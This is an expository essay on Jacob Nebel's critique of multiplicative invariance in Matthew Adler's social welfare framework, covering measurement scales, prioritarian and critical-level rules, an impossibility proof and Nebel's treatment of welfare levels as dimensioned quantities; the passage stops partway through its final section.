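# Jacob M. Nebel's "Utils and Shmutils": does the scale of welfare constrain how welfare should be aggregated?

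## Why would the choice of a unit of welfare matter to ethics?

Jacob M. Nebel's *Utils and Shmutils* (2021) is a review essay on Matthew D. Adler's *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019), which introduces a method economists use to compare how well people fare under different policies. Nebel argues that Adler and the economists he follows correctly hold that welfare has no natural unit, but falsely conclude from this that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number can never change which of two distributions is better.

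Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person. A government that chooses between two tax schemes, or two climate policies, will usually make some people better off and others worse off whichever it picks, so it needs some way to combine the gains and losses. The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson introduced a method for doing this in the 1930s and 1940s, and Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen developed it further. Adler, a legal scholar at Duke University, argues that it works better than cost-benefit analysis, which policy makers use more widely. Nebel thinks Adler's book succeeds in making this case, but he disputes an idea about measurement that Adler shares with most of the economic literature. Philosophers have paid little attention to this idea, even though it affects what they can consistently believe about equality and population.

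### The measure and the rule

Adler's framework has two main tools. One is a welfare measure, a function that takes an outcome and returns a list of numbers, one for each person. If Ann's number in some outcome is 2 and Bob's is 4, the list (2, 4) represents the distribution of welfare in that outcome. Each number covers a whole life. Adler and Decancq (2021) point out in *Well-Being Measurement* that measuring welfare year by year would give each person a series of numbers. They also explain that an "outcome" is a simplified model of a possible world, describing such things as each person's income, health and leisure in as much detail as an analyst can manage. The numbers are supposed to represent both levels of welfare (Ann is better off than Bob, or better off in this outcome than in that one) and differences in welfare (Ann's loss is smaller than Bob's gain).

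The other tool is the social welfare function, or SWF, a rule that ranks these lists from better to worse. The utilitarian SWF ranks a list higher the larger the sum of its numbers. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they transform each number before adding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) requires the transformation to be strictly increasing and strictly concave, so more welfare always adds to the total, but a given increment adds less the better off the person already is. If the transformation is the square root, for example, raising someone from 1 to 4 adds one to the total, and adding one more takes a larger gain, from 4 to 9.

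(There is also a third component, for ranking policies whose outcomes are uncertain. The argument about units does not need it.)

Adler presents the approach as welfarist and consequentialist. Welfarists think that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the welfare in it, and consequentialists think that the rightness of an act depends only on the goodness of its outcome. Nebel holds, I think rightly, that SWFs matter even to someone who accepts neither view, because the framework requires only a much weaker assumption.

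Nebel uses "better" to mean only better with respect to welfare, which matters even if it is not all that matters. Ranking outcomes this way does not settle what anyone ought to do, so a person who believes in rights, or in constraints on what one may do for the greater good, can still give the ranking some weight.

### Scales, and what a change of scale leaves alone

What do the numbers in the list (2, 4) tell us? That depends on the kind of scale they come from.

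The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal, meaning that its numbers only rank minerals by hardness. Gypsum is at 2, topaz at 8 and diamond at 10, but any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. Nebel (2023) observes in *The Sum of Well-Being* that diamond's number is the sum of the other two, though there is no sense in which diamond's hardness is the sum of gypsum's and topaz's.

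Celsius temperature is an interval scale, which means that its zero and its unit are both arbitrary. So 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C (in Fahrenheit these are 68° and 50°). Ratios of differences, however, are meaningful. A rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C, and the ratio is the same in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

Mass has a ratio scale, on which only the unit is arbitrary. Zero grams is no mass at all, and a 6 kg object has twice the mass of a 3 kg object whether we measure in grams or kilograms. On an absolute scale, the unit isn't arbitrary either. If a book has 334 pages, 334 is the only correct answer to how many pages it has. Measurement theorists sometimes say that probability has an absolute scale too, though Nebel suspects that many philosophers would call the range from 0 to 1 a convenient convention.

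An admissible rescaling is a change from one measure to another that contains the same information. For mass, this means multiplying every number by the same positive constant. For temperature on an interval scale, adding a constant is also admissible, and for hardness, any change that preserves the order is. An absolute scale allows no change to the numbers.

A welfare scale also may or may not support comparisons between people. Suppose that one outcome has the list (2, 4) and another has (3, 3), with Ann's number first. If welfare is only ordinal and we cannot compare Ann's welfare with Bob's, we can infer only that the second outcome is better for Ann and the first is better for Bob. We cannot infer that Ann and Bob are equally well off in the second outcome, even though both have a 3. The lists (3, 12) and (4, 7) would represent the same information, but (4, 12) and (3, 7) would reverse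 the order of the two outcomes for Ann.

Building on this idea, Adler's Fundamental Principle of Invariance requires an SWF to be "invariant to admissible rescalings of the well-being measure". If two measures contain the same information about people's welfare, the SWF has to rank outcomes the same way whichever measure supplies the lists. This seems hard to object to. Nebel compares violating the principle to being willing to run a distance given in miles but not the same distance given in kilometers, or to changing one's mind between two job offers when the salaries are converted from dollars to cents.

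The principle can still be very restrictive, especially when there is little information about welfare. A less informative scale has more admissible rescalings, and the SWF must give the same ranking under all of them. In the least informative case above, each person has a separate ordinal scale. If we also assume the strong Pareto principle, on which an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one, the only SWFs left are serial dictatorships. In a serial dictatorship, one person's welfare settles every comparison except those where that person is equally well off, which a second person's welfare settles, and so on. This result is closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, report Sen's finding that Arrow's negative conclusion holds even if each person's welfare has an interval scale, as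 long as welfare can't be compared between people. They regard richer information about welfare as the most promising way to avoid that conclusion.

An absolute scale, the richest kind, would make the principle trivial, since every social welfare function would satisfy it. But an absolute scale would require one correct number for how well off you are, which Nebel finds absurd. Adler settles for a ratio scale on which people's levels are comparable. In *Ethics without Numbers* (2024), Nebel describes this as the strongest kind of scale on which welfare could plausibly be measured. A ratio scale needs a real zero, and a common candidate is the level of a neutral life, one that is neither worth living nor worth not living.

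### From no privileged unit to multiplicative invariance

Suppose the welfare levels of Ann and Bob, in that order, are (2, 2) in one distribution and (1, 4) in another. On Adler's scale, Bob is four times as well off as Ann in the second. Ann is twice as well off in the first as in the second, and Bob is half as well off. Moving from the first to the second gives Bob a gain twice the size of Ann's loss. All of these statements remain true if we multiply every number by 0.1, which gives (0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4). Only the particular numbers change, and on a ratio scale they carry no information in themselves.

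The argument then runs as follows.

1. Welfare has at most a ratio scale, so no unit of welfare is the correct one.
2. If one measure represents people's welfare accurately, then so does any measure that assigns everyone k times as large a number, where k is positive.
3. By the Fundamental Principle of Invariance, an SWF must rank outcomes the same way under both measures.
4. So multiplying every number in two lists by the same positive k can never change how an SWF ranks them.

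The last line is multiplicative invariance, which Adler calls invariance to common ratio rescalings. It has wide support among economists who work on SWFs. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, a survey of such conditions, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) state it but caution that they find ratios intuitive only where all the numbers have the same sign. For example, it would be odd to compute the ratio of one branch's profit to another branch's loss within a firm. They add that someone who cares only about the mathematical transformation may ignore this restriction.

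Nebel illustrates the argument with two made-up units. A util is the welfare of some arbitrary life to which our measure assigns the number 1. A shmutil is another unit, convertible to utils at a fixed rate, as kilograms are to grams. Suppose one shmutil is worth ten utils. Then the distribution (2, 2) in utils is (0.2, 0.2) in shmutils, and (1, 4) is (0.1, 0.4), but nobody's life has changed. If an SWF ranks the first distribution higher in utils but the second higher in shmutils, we would have to find out which unit is the right one before we could tell which distribution is really better. That is no more sensible than asking whether mass really comes in grams or in kilograms. Adler makes the same point, arguing that an SWF that treats the two measures differently would have to depend on something beyond levels, differences and ratios, and asks, "What additional well-being information can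 there be?"

Some rules pass this test and others appear to fail it. Here are three of them, applied to the bare numbers in each list:

| Rule | (2, 2) | (1, 4) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Sum of square roots | 2.83 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Sum of −e^(−w) | −0.27 | −0.39 | −1.64 | −1.58 |

The utilitarian sum is higher for Ann and Bob's unequal distribution in either unit. So is the sum of square roots, which belongs to the prioritarian family that economists call Atkinson SWFs. The square root of 0.1w is the square root of 0.1 times the square root of w, so changing the unit shrinks both distributions' totals by the same factor and cannot alter which is larger.

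The third rule, a Kolm-Pollak SWF, is also prioritarian. It replaces each person's welfare w with −e^(−w), where e is the constant 2.718…, and adds up the results. (All its totals are negative, so the one closer to zero is better.) It ranks (2, 2) above (1, 4) but (0.1, 0.4) above (0.2, 0.2). Here the multiplier ends up inside the exponent, where it changes the shape of the transformation and not just the size of the totals. Blackorby and Bossert's general formula has a parameter γ in the exponent, −e^(−γw). They note that the rule approaches utilitarianism as γ approaches zero, and approaches maximin, under which only the worst-off person's welfare counts, as γ grows without limit. Multiplying everyone's number by 0.1 has the same effect as cutting γ from 1 to 0.1, so the change of unit makes the rule much more nearly utilitarian, and Bob's large gain now outweighs Ann's loss. The ranking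 switches at a multiplier of about 0.48, so a unit worth slightly more than two utils is enough to reverse it.

If the argument is sound, the absence of a natural unit of welfare alone rules out Kolm-Pollak social welfare functions and several other rivals to utilitarianism. Nebel accepts the Fundamental Principle of Invariance but denies that multiplicative invariance follows from it.

### What utilitarianism needs from a scale

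Utilitarianism passes the test because a common change of unit multiplies every total by the same number, which leaves its ranking unchanged. But its ranking can change if we change the units separately for different people. If we keep Ann's figures in utils and put only Bob's in shmutils, (2, 2) becomes (2, 0.2) and (1, 4) becomes (1, 0.4). The totals go from 4 and 5 to 2.2 and 1.4, which reverses the ranking. This is why d'Aspremont and Gevers hold that adding up people's numbers makes sense only if the units are comparable from one person to another.

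The zero matters less, at least when the same people exist in both outcomes. If we add 10 to Ann's number in both outcomes and leave Bob's alone, the lists become (12, 2) and (11, 4). The totals are now 14 and 15, and the gap between them is still 1, because whatever we add to Ann's number cancels out. We could even choose a different zero for each person, though we could then no longer say whether Ann is better off than Bob. A utilitarian only needs to know that Ann would lose one unit and Bob would gain two of the same units. An interval scale with comparable gains and losses is enough for that, so utilitarianism for a fixed population needs less than the ratio scale that Adler assumes.

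When the number of people varies, though, moving the zero can change which outcome has the greater total. If one outcome contains one person at level 10 and another contains two people at level 4 each, the totals are 10 and 8, so (10) is better than (4, 4). Adding 5 to every level moves the zero and turns these into (15) and (9, 9). The totals are now 15 and 18, so the outcome with two people is better. The shift no longer cancels because it is added once for each person, and one outcome has more people. Multiplying every level by a positive number k still preserves the ranking, since 10k is more than 8k.

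A utilitarian who wants to compare total welfare across populations of different sizes therefore needs a non-arbitrary way to say which lives have zero welfare, but does not need to say how large a util is. As Nebel explains in *The Sum of Well-Being*, we cannot tell whether an extra person would raise or lower the total unless we know whether that person's welfare would be positive or negative, and an interval scale does not contain this information. Comparing average welfare does not require a non-arbitrary zero. In the example, the averages are 10 and 4 before the shift and 15 and 9 after it, so their order stays the same wherever the zero is.

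## Which moral views does multiplicative invariance rule out?

Adler is a prioritarian, and multiplicative invariance limits the kinds of prioritarianism that Adler can accept. The case for prioritarianism in *Measuring Social Welfare* rests on five axioms. One is the strong Pareto principle described earlier. The other four are:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference who has which level of welfare, so (1, 4) and (4, 1) are equally good.
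- Pigou-Dalton: taking some welfare from a better-off person and giving the same amount to a worse-off person makes things better, as long as the gap between them shrinks and nobody else gains or loses. So (2, 4) is better than (1, 5).
- Separability: the ranking of two distributions does not depend on the welfare of people who fare equally well in both.
- Continuity: if one distribution is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change.

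Utilitarianism violates Pigou-Dalton, because (2, 4) and (1, 5) have the same total. Rank-weighted rules, which weight each person's welfare according to their place in the order from worst off to best off, violate separability. Leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off person affected by a choice, violates continuity. It ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2), but lowering the first person's level in (1, 3) even slightly, say to 0.999, reverses the ranking. Of the SWFs that Adler considers, only the prioritarian ones satisfy all five axioms.

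There are still infinitely many of these, and Adler uses multiplicative invariance to choose among them. The ones that pass are the Atkinson SWFs, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. They add up

w^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

for each person, where w is the person's welfare and γ is a positive number that sets how much priority the worse off get. (This is not the γ in the Kolm-Pollak formula.) When γ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so log w takes its place. When γ is 1/2, it gives 2√w, which amounts to the sum of square roots. As in that case, multiplying everyone's welfare by k only multiplies each total by a constant, here k^(1−γ). In the logarithmic case it adds log k for each person, which cannot affect the ranking if the number of people is fixed.

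### Lives below zero

If zero is the level of a neutral life, then a life of unrelieved suffering presumably has negative welfare. Atkinson SWFs require everyone's welfare to be at least zero, and above zero if γ is 1 or more, so they can't be applied to such a life. Adler acknowledges this "significant downside" in a footnote.

With γ at 1/2, for example, the formula requires taking the square root of a negative number if anyone's welfare is negative. One such person leaves the total undefined, and the SWF then cannot rank anything. Even if everyone actually has a good life, the rule does not imply that reducing someone's welfare below zero would be worse.

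For some other values of γ, the formula is defined but gives the wrong answer. With γ at 3, a life at level −1 contributes −0.5 to the total and a life at level −2 contributes −0.125, which is larger, so making a miserable life twice as bad counts as an improvement. With γ at 2/3, the formula is three times the cube root of w. If Ann is at −1 and Bob is at −8, the total is −9. If we take one unit from Bob and give it to Ann, the distribution becomes (0, −9) and the total rises to about −6.2. The rule therefore recommends a transfer from the worse off to the better off, the opposite of what prioritarians want.

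Adler could reserve Atkinson SWFs for choices in which every life is worth living and will remain so. Nebel replies that there are no such choices, at least none that we can identify with certainty. Adler ranks uncertain policies by expected social welfare, so a small chance that someone has a life below zero brings all these problems back. We would also need another SWF for the remaining choices, and then it is hard to see why we shouldn't use that one for every choice.

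Another response is to move the zero to the worst level that anyone reaches in any available option, so that no number is negative. Nebel tests this with γ at 1/2. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can benefit either each by 1 unit or Bob alone by 3. Their present level is the lowest available, so the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3). The totals are 4 and about 3.46, so benefiting both is better.

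Adding a third option that would make both of them 100 units worse off moves the zero down by 100, even though nobody would want to choose it. The first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), with totals of about 40.20 and 40.30, so benefiting Bob alone now has the higher total. Someone who wanted to help Bob at Ann's expense could get that result just by proposing a terrible third option.

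We might instead fix the zero permanently at the worst possible life. Nebel doubts that there is one, since for any bad life we can imagine another with more suffering. The idea also has strange results when the size of the population varies. If γ is less than 1, every life adds something positive to the total. This leads to a version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, which says that for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better. In this version, the lives in the larger population don't have to be worth living, only slightly better than the worst possible life.

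If γ is greater than 1, every life lowers the total. With γ at 2, a horrible life at level 1 contributes −1 and a wonderful life at level 100 contributes −0.01, so 101 wonderful lives are worse than one horrible life. The logarithmic case avoids both results, but it is no longer multiplicatively invariant when the number of people varies. For example, (1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) both have a total of zero, but when every level is doubled, (2, 2, 2) has a greater total than (2, 2).

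In *Ethics without Numbers*, Nebel gives a further reason to allow negative welfare. Suppose that adding two levels of welfare means living one life and then another. If all welfare were positive, living your life and then a life of torture would be better for you than living your life and then dying.

### The impossibility proof

No prioritarian social welfare function can be multiplicatively invariant if it covers both positive and negative welfare. Blackorby and Donaldson (1982), in *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions*, worked out which rules are compatible with this kind of invariance, and Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, gave another proof of the impossibility. Nebel's proof needs a population of only four people.

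The argument starts with all four people at zero and a trade in which the first person gains 1 unit and the second loses w units. For some positive w, this trade must make things neither better nor worse. If we hold the first person at 1 and gradually lower the second from 0 to −1, we begin at (1, 0, 0, 0), which is better than (0, 0, 0, 0) by strong Pareto. We end at (1, −1, 0, 0), which is worse by Pigou-Dalton, since transferring one unit from the first person to the second would bring both to zero. By continuity, there is some level −w in between at which the distribution is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).

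The rest of the proof goes as follows.

1. (1, −w, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), for the reason just given.
2. (2, −2w, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). This follows from line 1 by multiplicative invariance, with everyone's welfare doubled.
3. (1, −2w, 1, 0) is better than (2, −2w, 0, 0). This is a Pigou-Dalton transfer of one unit from the first person to the third.
4. (1, −w, 1, −w) is better than (1, −2w, 1, 0). This is a Pigou-Dalton transfer of w units from the fourth person to the second.
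5. So (1, −w, 1, −w) is better than (0, 0, 0, 0), by lines 2, 3 and 4.
6. (1, −w, 1, −w) is as good as (0, 0, 1, −w). This follows from line 1 by separability, because the only difference is that the third and fourth people, who fare the same on both sides of the comparison, are now at 1 and −w instead of 0 and 0.
7. (0, 0, 1, −w) is as good as (1, −w, 0, 0), by anonymity, and so as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), by line 1.
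8. So (1, −w, 1, −w) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), by lines 6 and 7. This contradicts line 5.

The intuition comes from comparing two ways to double a neutral trade. We can make the trade once with each of two pairs of people, and the result should still be neutral. Or we can make it at double size with one pair, which concentrates the gain on one person and the loss on another. Prioritarians should think this second option is worse, but multiplicative invariance requires it to be neutral as well.

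A Kolm-Pollak SWF satisfies the five axioms even when welfare is negative, and it avoids the contradiction because line 2 does not hold for it. We can also avoid the contradiction by giving up Pigou-Dalton while keeping the other four axioms and multiplicative invariance. Blackorby and Bossert report that, for a society of at least three people, this leaves only rules that add up a value for each person's welfare w. That value is w^r if w is at or above zero and −β(−w)^r if w is below zero, where r and β are positive numbers.

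None of these rules is much use to a prioritarian. If r is less than 1, the rule gives priority to the worse off among people above zero but to the better off among people below it. With r at 1/2 and β at 1, raising someone from −1 to 0 adds 1 to the total, while raising someone from −9 to −8 adds only about 0.17. If r is greater than 1, the reverse is true. If r equals 1, the rule is utilitarian on each side of zero, though a β above 1 gives extra weight to welfare below it. With β at 2, w in the proof is 1/2 and the doubled trade is still neutral, but the transfer in line 3 makes no difference because both people are at or above zero. A prioritarian who accepted this rule would have to give no priority to someone whose life is barely worth living over someone whose life is wonderful.

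A defender of multiplicative invariance might treat the proof as an easy refutation of prioritarianism. Nebel grants that one can reasonably deny some of the prioritarian axioms, but finds them more ethically compelling than multiplicative invariance.

### Adding people to the population

Multiplicative invariance also rules out views held by many philosophers who are not prioritarians. Critical-level utilitarians, for example, subtract a fixed positive "critical level" from each person's welfare and add up the results, so adding a person makes an outcome better only if that person's welfare is above the critical level. The view is attractive partly because it avoids the repugnant conclusion. Lives barely worth living fall below the critical level, so they count against an outcome however many there are.

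Suppose the critical level is 5. The distribution (10) then has a value of 5 and (10, 1) a value of 5 − 4 = 1, so adding the second person makes things worse. If we multiply everyone's welfare by ten, (100) has a value of 95 and (100, 10) a value of 95 + 5 = 100, so adding the second person now makes things better. Nebel's version of the example works for any critical level between 1 and 10.

The same conflict arises for any fixed critical level other than zero. If adding someone at level c to (10) leaves its value unchanged, then by multiplicative invariance adding someone at 10c to (100) must also leave its value unchanged. A fixed critical level is the same in both cases, so c must equal 10c, which is true only if c is zero. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size*, proved the corresponding result for incomes, that if multiplying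 all incomes by the same number never changes a ranking, the critical level of income must change in the same proportion. A critical level for welfare can therefore be positive and still satisfy multiplicative invariance, but only if it varies with the welfare of existing people, as it does in average utilitarianism, where the critical level is the average itself.

In a paper with Nicolas Treich, Adler appeals to multiplicative invariance to defend the Atkinson formula. In the same paper, he adopts a critical-level form of prioritarianism, which avoids the strange results about horrible and wonderful lives but violates multiplicative invariance when the population varies. Nebel calls this combination "dialectically unstable". The supposed reason for accepting multiplicative invariance is that welfare has no natural unit, and that reason applies equally when we compare populations of different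 sizes.

The constraints are tighter still if welfare has only an interval scale. The invariance condition is then that a ranking cannot change when we multiply everyone's welfare by the same positive number or add the same amount to everyone's. The economist Eric Maskin proved that, for a fixed population of at least three people, only utilitarianism satisfies this condition together with strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and continuity. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems*, found that when the number of people can vary, only average utilitarianism satisfies Maskin's axioms and the further assumption that every distribution has some critical level.

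To see why, suppose that adding a third person at level 8 to (10, 10) would make things neither better nor worse. Doubling every number and subtracting 10 is an admissible rescaling on an interval scale. It leaves (10, 10) unchanged but turns (10, 10, 8) into (10, 10, 6). So (10, 10, 6) would also have to be as good as (10, 10), and therefore as good as (10, 10, 8), which contradicts strong Pareto. Only level 10 for the third person avoids this contradiction, because it is the only level that the rescaling leaves unchanged. Populations of the same size are ranked by their totals, so (5, 15) is as good as (10, 10), which is as good as (10, 10, 10). This means that populations of any size are ranked by their average welfare.

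Few people would want to accept average utilitarianism, because it can count the creation of a miserable life as an improvement. If two people have welfare levels of −10, adding a third at −7 raises the average to −9. Total utilitarianism avoids this result, but it needs more than an interval scale.

### Thresholds and gaps

Under multiplicative invariance, the only facts about welfare levels that can matter are their ratios and whether they are above or below zero. We ordinarily recognize other differences, such as the difference between a wonderful life and one barely worth living. If we divided the welfare of a wonderful life by a large enough number, the result would presumably be a life barely worth living. A choice between distributions of wonderful lives can therefore have the same ratios as a choice between distributions of lives barely worth living, and we would have to decide both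 in the same way.

Sufficientarians, who give priority to people below a threshold of adequate welfare, reject multiplicative invariance unless their threshold is zero. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, describe a rule that ranks outcomes by total welfare if everyone reaches a minimum acceptable level in both, and otherwise by the welfare of the worst-off person. Suppose the minimum is 25. The rule ranks (40, 70) above (50, 50), because everyone has enough in both and the total is 110 against 100. If everyone's welfare falls by half, the choice is between (20, 35) and (25, 25). Someone in the first distribution is now below the minimum, so the rule compares the worst-off people and ranks the second distribution higher, 25 against 20.

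Adler accepts that sufficientarians must reject multiplicative invariance. His separate objection to their view is that it violates Pigou-Dalton. Nebel points out that this objection is weaker if multiplicative invariance is true, because prioritarians would then have to give up one of their own axioms to deal with negative welfare.

Nebel claims only that sufficientarianism and critical-level utilitarianism are "live ethical options", which we should not dismiss as confusions about measurement. He does not argue that either is correct, and notes that both face other problems. Adler already thinks that one level of welfare, the zero level, is morally significant, and Nebel asks why other levels could not be.

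Nebel says the same about certain views of inequality. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm distinguished relative measures of inequality, which stay the same when everyone's amount grows by the same percentage, from absolute measures, which depend on the differences between people's amounts. Kolm's example was the settlement of the French strikes of May 1968, which raised everyone's pay by the same percentage. Laborers earning 80 pounds a month got 10 more, and executives earning 800 got 100 more. The ratio between their pay was unchanged, but the gap grew from 720 pounds to 810, and the radicals felt cheated. Someone could also measure inequality of welfare by absolute differences.

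Suppose an egalitarian thinks that (0, 4) and (1, 1) are equally good, because the greater total in the first exactly makes up for its inequality. Multiplicative invariance then requires (0, 100) and (25, 25) to be equally good. But the philosopher Larry Temkin suggests that the badness of inequality may not be proportional to its size. If a gap of 100 is more than 25 times as bad as a gap of 4, then (25, 25) is better.

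Nebel then says that egalitarians with an absolute measure of inequality will reject multiplicative invariance, but this is true only if they also accept something like Temkin's suggestion. Consider a rule that multiplies the worse-off person's welfare by 1.5 and the better-off person's by 0.5, then adds the results. This is the same as subtracting half the gap between them from their total welfare, so the rule's measure of inequality is absolute. It gives (0, 4) and (1, 1) a value of 2 each. When welfare is multiplied by 25, the outcomes become (0, 100) and (25, 25), and they are still equally good, at 50 each, as multiplicative invariance requires. Sakamoto (2021) notes in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?* that such rank-weighted rules are available even on an interval scale, but that they cannot take account of how badly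 off people are in themselves. They therefore cannot accommodate another of Temkin's suggestions, that inequality matters more among the badly off than among the well off.

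## How does Nebel answer the argument?

Suppose every number in a list of welfare levels doubles. Everyone may have become twice as well off, or we may have switched to a unit half the size, in which case nobody's welfare has changed. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, noticed that multiplicative invariance treats these two cases alike. It seems reasonable that a change of unit should not affect the ranking. But Sen thought it "quite a restriction" to require the same when everyone is really better off, since the ranking might depend on how well off people are in general. He did not propose a way to separate the two cases.

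Morreau and Weymark show how a real change in welfare can be confused with a change of unit. Their rule, described above, ranks (40, 70) over (50, 50) because everyone reaches the minimum of 25. When everyone's welfare falls by half, it ranks (25, 25) over (20, 35). Now suppose that we also halve the unit. The numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50), though people are still only half as well off as they were at the start. Only the unit changed in this last step, so the equal distribution should still rank higher. But a rule that depends only on the numbers must rank these lists as it did at the start, with the unequal distribution higher. Such a rule can be unaffected by changes of unit only if it is also unaffected by the corresponding real changes in welfare.

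### A ranking for each scale

Morreau and Weymark therefore give the rule both the numbers and the scale they come from, which includes an interpretation of what each number means. Each scale then has its own ranking of lists. Imagine, as they suggest, that welfare is just life expectancy, and that the minimum is 25 years. If the numbers are in years, (40, 70) ranks above (50, 50). If they are in half-years, the minimum is 50, so the person at 40 falls below it and (50, 50) ranks higher.

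Nebel objects that this approach seems to "abandon the project" of finding one function that ranks distributions whichever of several equivalent scales we use. This is a little harsh, because Morreau and Weymark also require the rankings for different scales to agree whenever the scales differ only in their unit, so choosing the ranking for one scale determines the rankings for the others. But their framework needs this extra requirement to connect a minimum of 25 on one scale with a minimum of 50 on another. If the minimum is itself an amount of welfare, the requirement is unnecessary, because both numbers represent the same amount, just as 25 years and 50 half-years are the same amount of time.

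In *Ethics without Numbers*, Nebel adds that the interpretations are obscure. Morreau and Weymark compare welfare numbers to grades. A rubric can tell us what it takes to get an A, but it is less clear what could tell us what it takes to get a given welfare number. Their scales also specify only the order of the numbers, so it is hard to see how they could convey that one life is twice as good as another.

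### Amounts are not numbers

Nebel's own solution is to treat welfare levels as dimensioned quantities rather than numbers. A dimensioned quantity is an amount of something, such as 5 kg. When physicists write that force equals mass times acceleration, "mass" stands for a quantity of this kind, not a number such as 5. Nebel proposes that we likewise write a distribution of welfare as (1 util, 4 utils) instead of (1, 4), and write every SWF so that its units agree.

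5 kg is not a number, for two reasons. First, we can always multiply two numbers and add a third, but we can't do this with masses. 5 kg times 2 kg is 10 kg², and adding 3 kg to that makes no sense. We could drop the units and calculate 5 × 2 + 3 = 13, but 13 would not represent an amount of anything. The same calculation in grams gives 10,003,000, which matches neither 13 kg (13,000 g) nor 13 kg² (13,000,000 g²). Second, given any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. But 5 kg is not greater than, less than, or equal to 4 m. Nebel thinks the same is true of welfare, since it makes no sense to ask whether your welfare is greater than your height, or greater than π.

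If 5 kg is not a number, one answer is that it is the set of all possible objects with a certain mass. The set has to include merely possible objects. Otherwise, if nothing weighed π kg and nothing was π² m long, both sets would be empty, and the mass and the length would be the same thing. Nebel does not commit to any answer in the review essay, though he later leans toward the view that amounts are abstract entities that exist whether or not anything has them.

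The proposal does need some rules of arithmetic. We can add, subtract and compare amounts only if they are of the same kind, but we can multiply and divide amounts of any kind. Dividing one amount by another of the same kind gives a plain number. Nebel later admitted that he had assumed these operations make sense for welfare. He suggests that adding two levels of welfare means living one life and then another. In that case, a good life is three times as good as another if it is as good as living the other three times in a row.

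### Putting the units in

The utilitarian SWF needs no rewriting, because 1 util plus 4 utils is 5 utils. Nebel qualifies this in a footnote, crediting Skow (2011), *How to adjust utility for desert*, with the suggestion that the goodness of an outcome has a different dimension from a person's welfare. Nebel finds this plausible, since the goodness of one person's life does not seem comparable with the goodness of a whole distribution. Utilitarians might then need a constant to convert utils into units of social welfare, but this constant would multiply every total by the same positive amount, so it could not affect the ranking.

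Critical-level utilitarians subtract a critical level from each person's welfare. Since we cannot subtract a bare number from an amount of welfare, the critical level must also be an amount, such as 5 utils. With that level, (10 utils, 1 util) is worse than (10 utils), as before. If we measure in tenths of a util instead, the lists become (100) and (100, 10), but the critical level becomes 50. The totals after subtraction are 50 and 10, so adding the second person still makes things worse. The ranking changes only if people really become ten times better off, because the second person then has 10 utils, which is above the critical level of 5 utils.

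The Kolm-Pollak SWF takes a little more work. Its formula, −e^(−w), tells us to raise e to a power that depends on someone's welfare. We know what e² is, but e to the power of 2 utils is meaningless. Nebel writes the formula as

−e^(−λw)

and gives λ a unit of its own, "per util". If λ is 1 per util and w is 2 utils, then λw is simply 2. A fixed quantity with a unit, like λ or the critical level, is a dimensional constant. (Blackorby and Bossert's γ does the same job as λ, but economists usually treat it as a number.)

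In the example of Ann and Bob's two distributions, one util is 0.1 shmutils. If λ is 1 per util, it is also 10 per shmutil, just as a price of 1 dollar per gram is also 1,000 dollars per kilogram.

| | λ | Equal distribution | Total | Unequal distribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in utils | 1 per util | (2, 2) utils | −0.27 | (1, 4) utils | −0.39 |
| The same welfare in shmutils | 10 per shmutil | (0.2, 0.2) shmutils | −0.27 | (0.1, 0.4) shmutils | −0.39 |
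| A tenth of the welfare | 1 per util | (0.2, 0.2) utils | −1.64 | (0.1, 0.4) utils | −1.58 |

Changing the unit doesn't change the ranking, because the smaller welfare numbers and the larger λ cancel out. The reversal that seemed to be a serious problem for this SWF appears only in the last row, where everyone has a tenth of the welfare they had before.

A reversal is acceptable there. With λ at 1 per util, a small benefit counts about 20 times as much for someone at 1 util as for someone at 4 utils, but only about 1.35 times as much for someone at 0.1 utils as for someone at 0.4 utils. Bob gains twice as much as Ann loses in either case. But in the last row Ann is only slightly worse off than Bob, so a prioritarian can reasonably think that her claim is only slightly stronger and that Bob's larger gain outweighs her loss.

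Atkinson SWFs that use a power of welfare do not need a dimensional constant. The square root of 4 utils is 2 "root utils", a strange unit, but the same one for every distribution, so we can still compare the totals. The logarithmic version does need a constant, because 5 utils has no logarithm. We first have to divide w by some fixed amount of welfare. If the number of people is fixed, the choice of amount doesn't matter, because changing it adds the same number to every total. If the number of people varies, the chosen amount acts as a critical level, because a life at exactly that level adds log 1, which is zero. This explains why (1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) had the same total earlier while (2, 2) and (2, 2, 2) did not. Taking the logarithm of the bare number had set the critical level at 1, and doubling everyone's welfare moved them all above it.

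### Where the argument goes wrong

Nebel thinks economists use "rescaling" everyone's welfare by a common ratio to describe two different operations. The first is converting units. To convert utils to shmutils, we multiply by 0.1 shmutils per util. Since 0.1 shmutils and 1 util are the same amount, this is multiplication by 1. The resulting list contains the same amounts of welfare as the original, so an SWF should rank it the same way. The second operation is multiplying everyone's welfare by the plain number 0.1, which gives a different list, in which each person has a tenth as much welfare.

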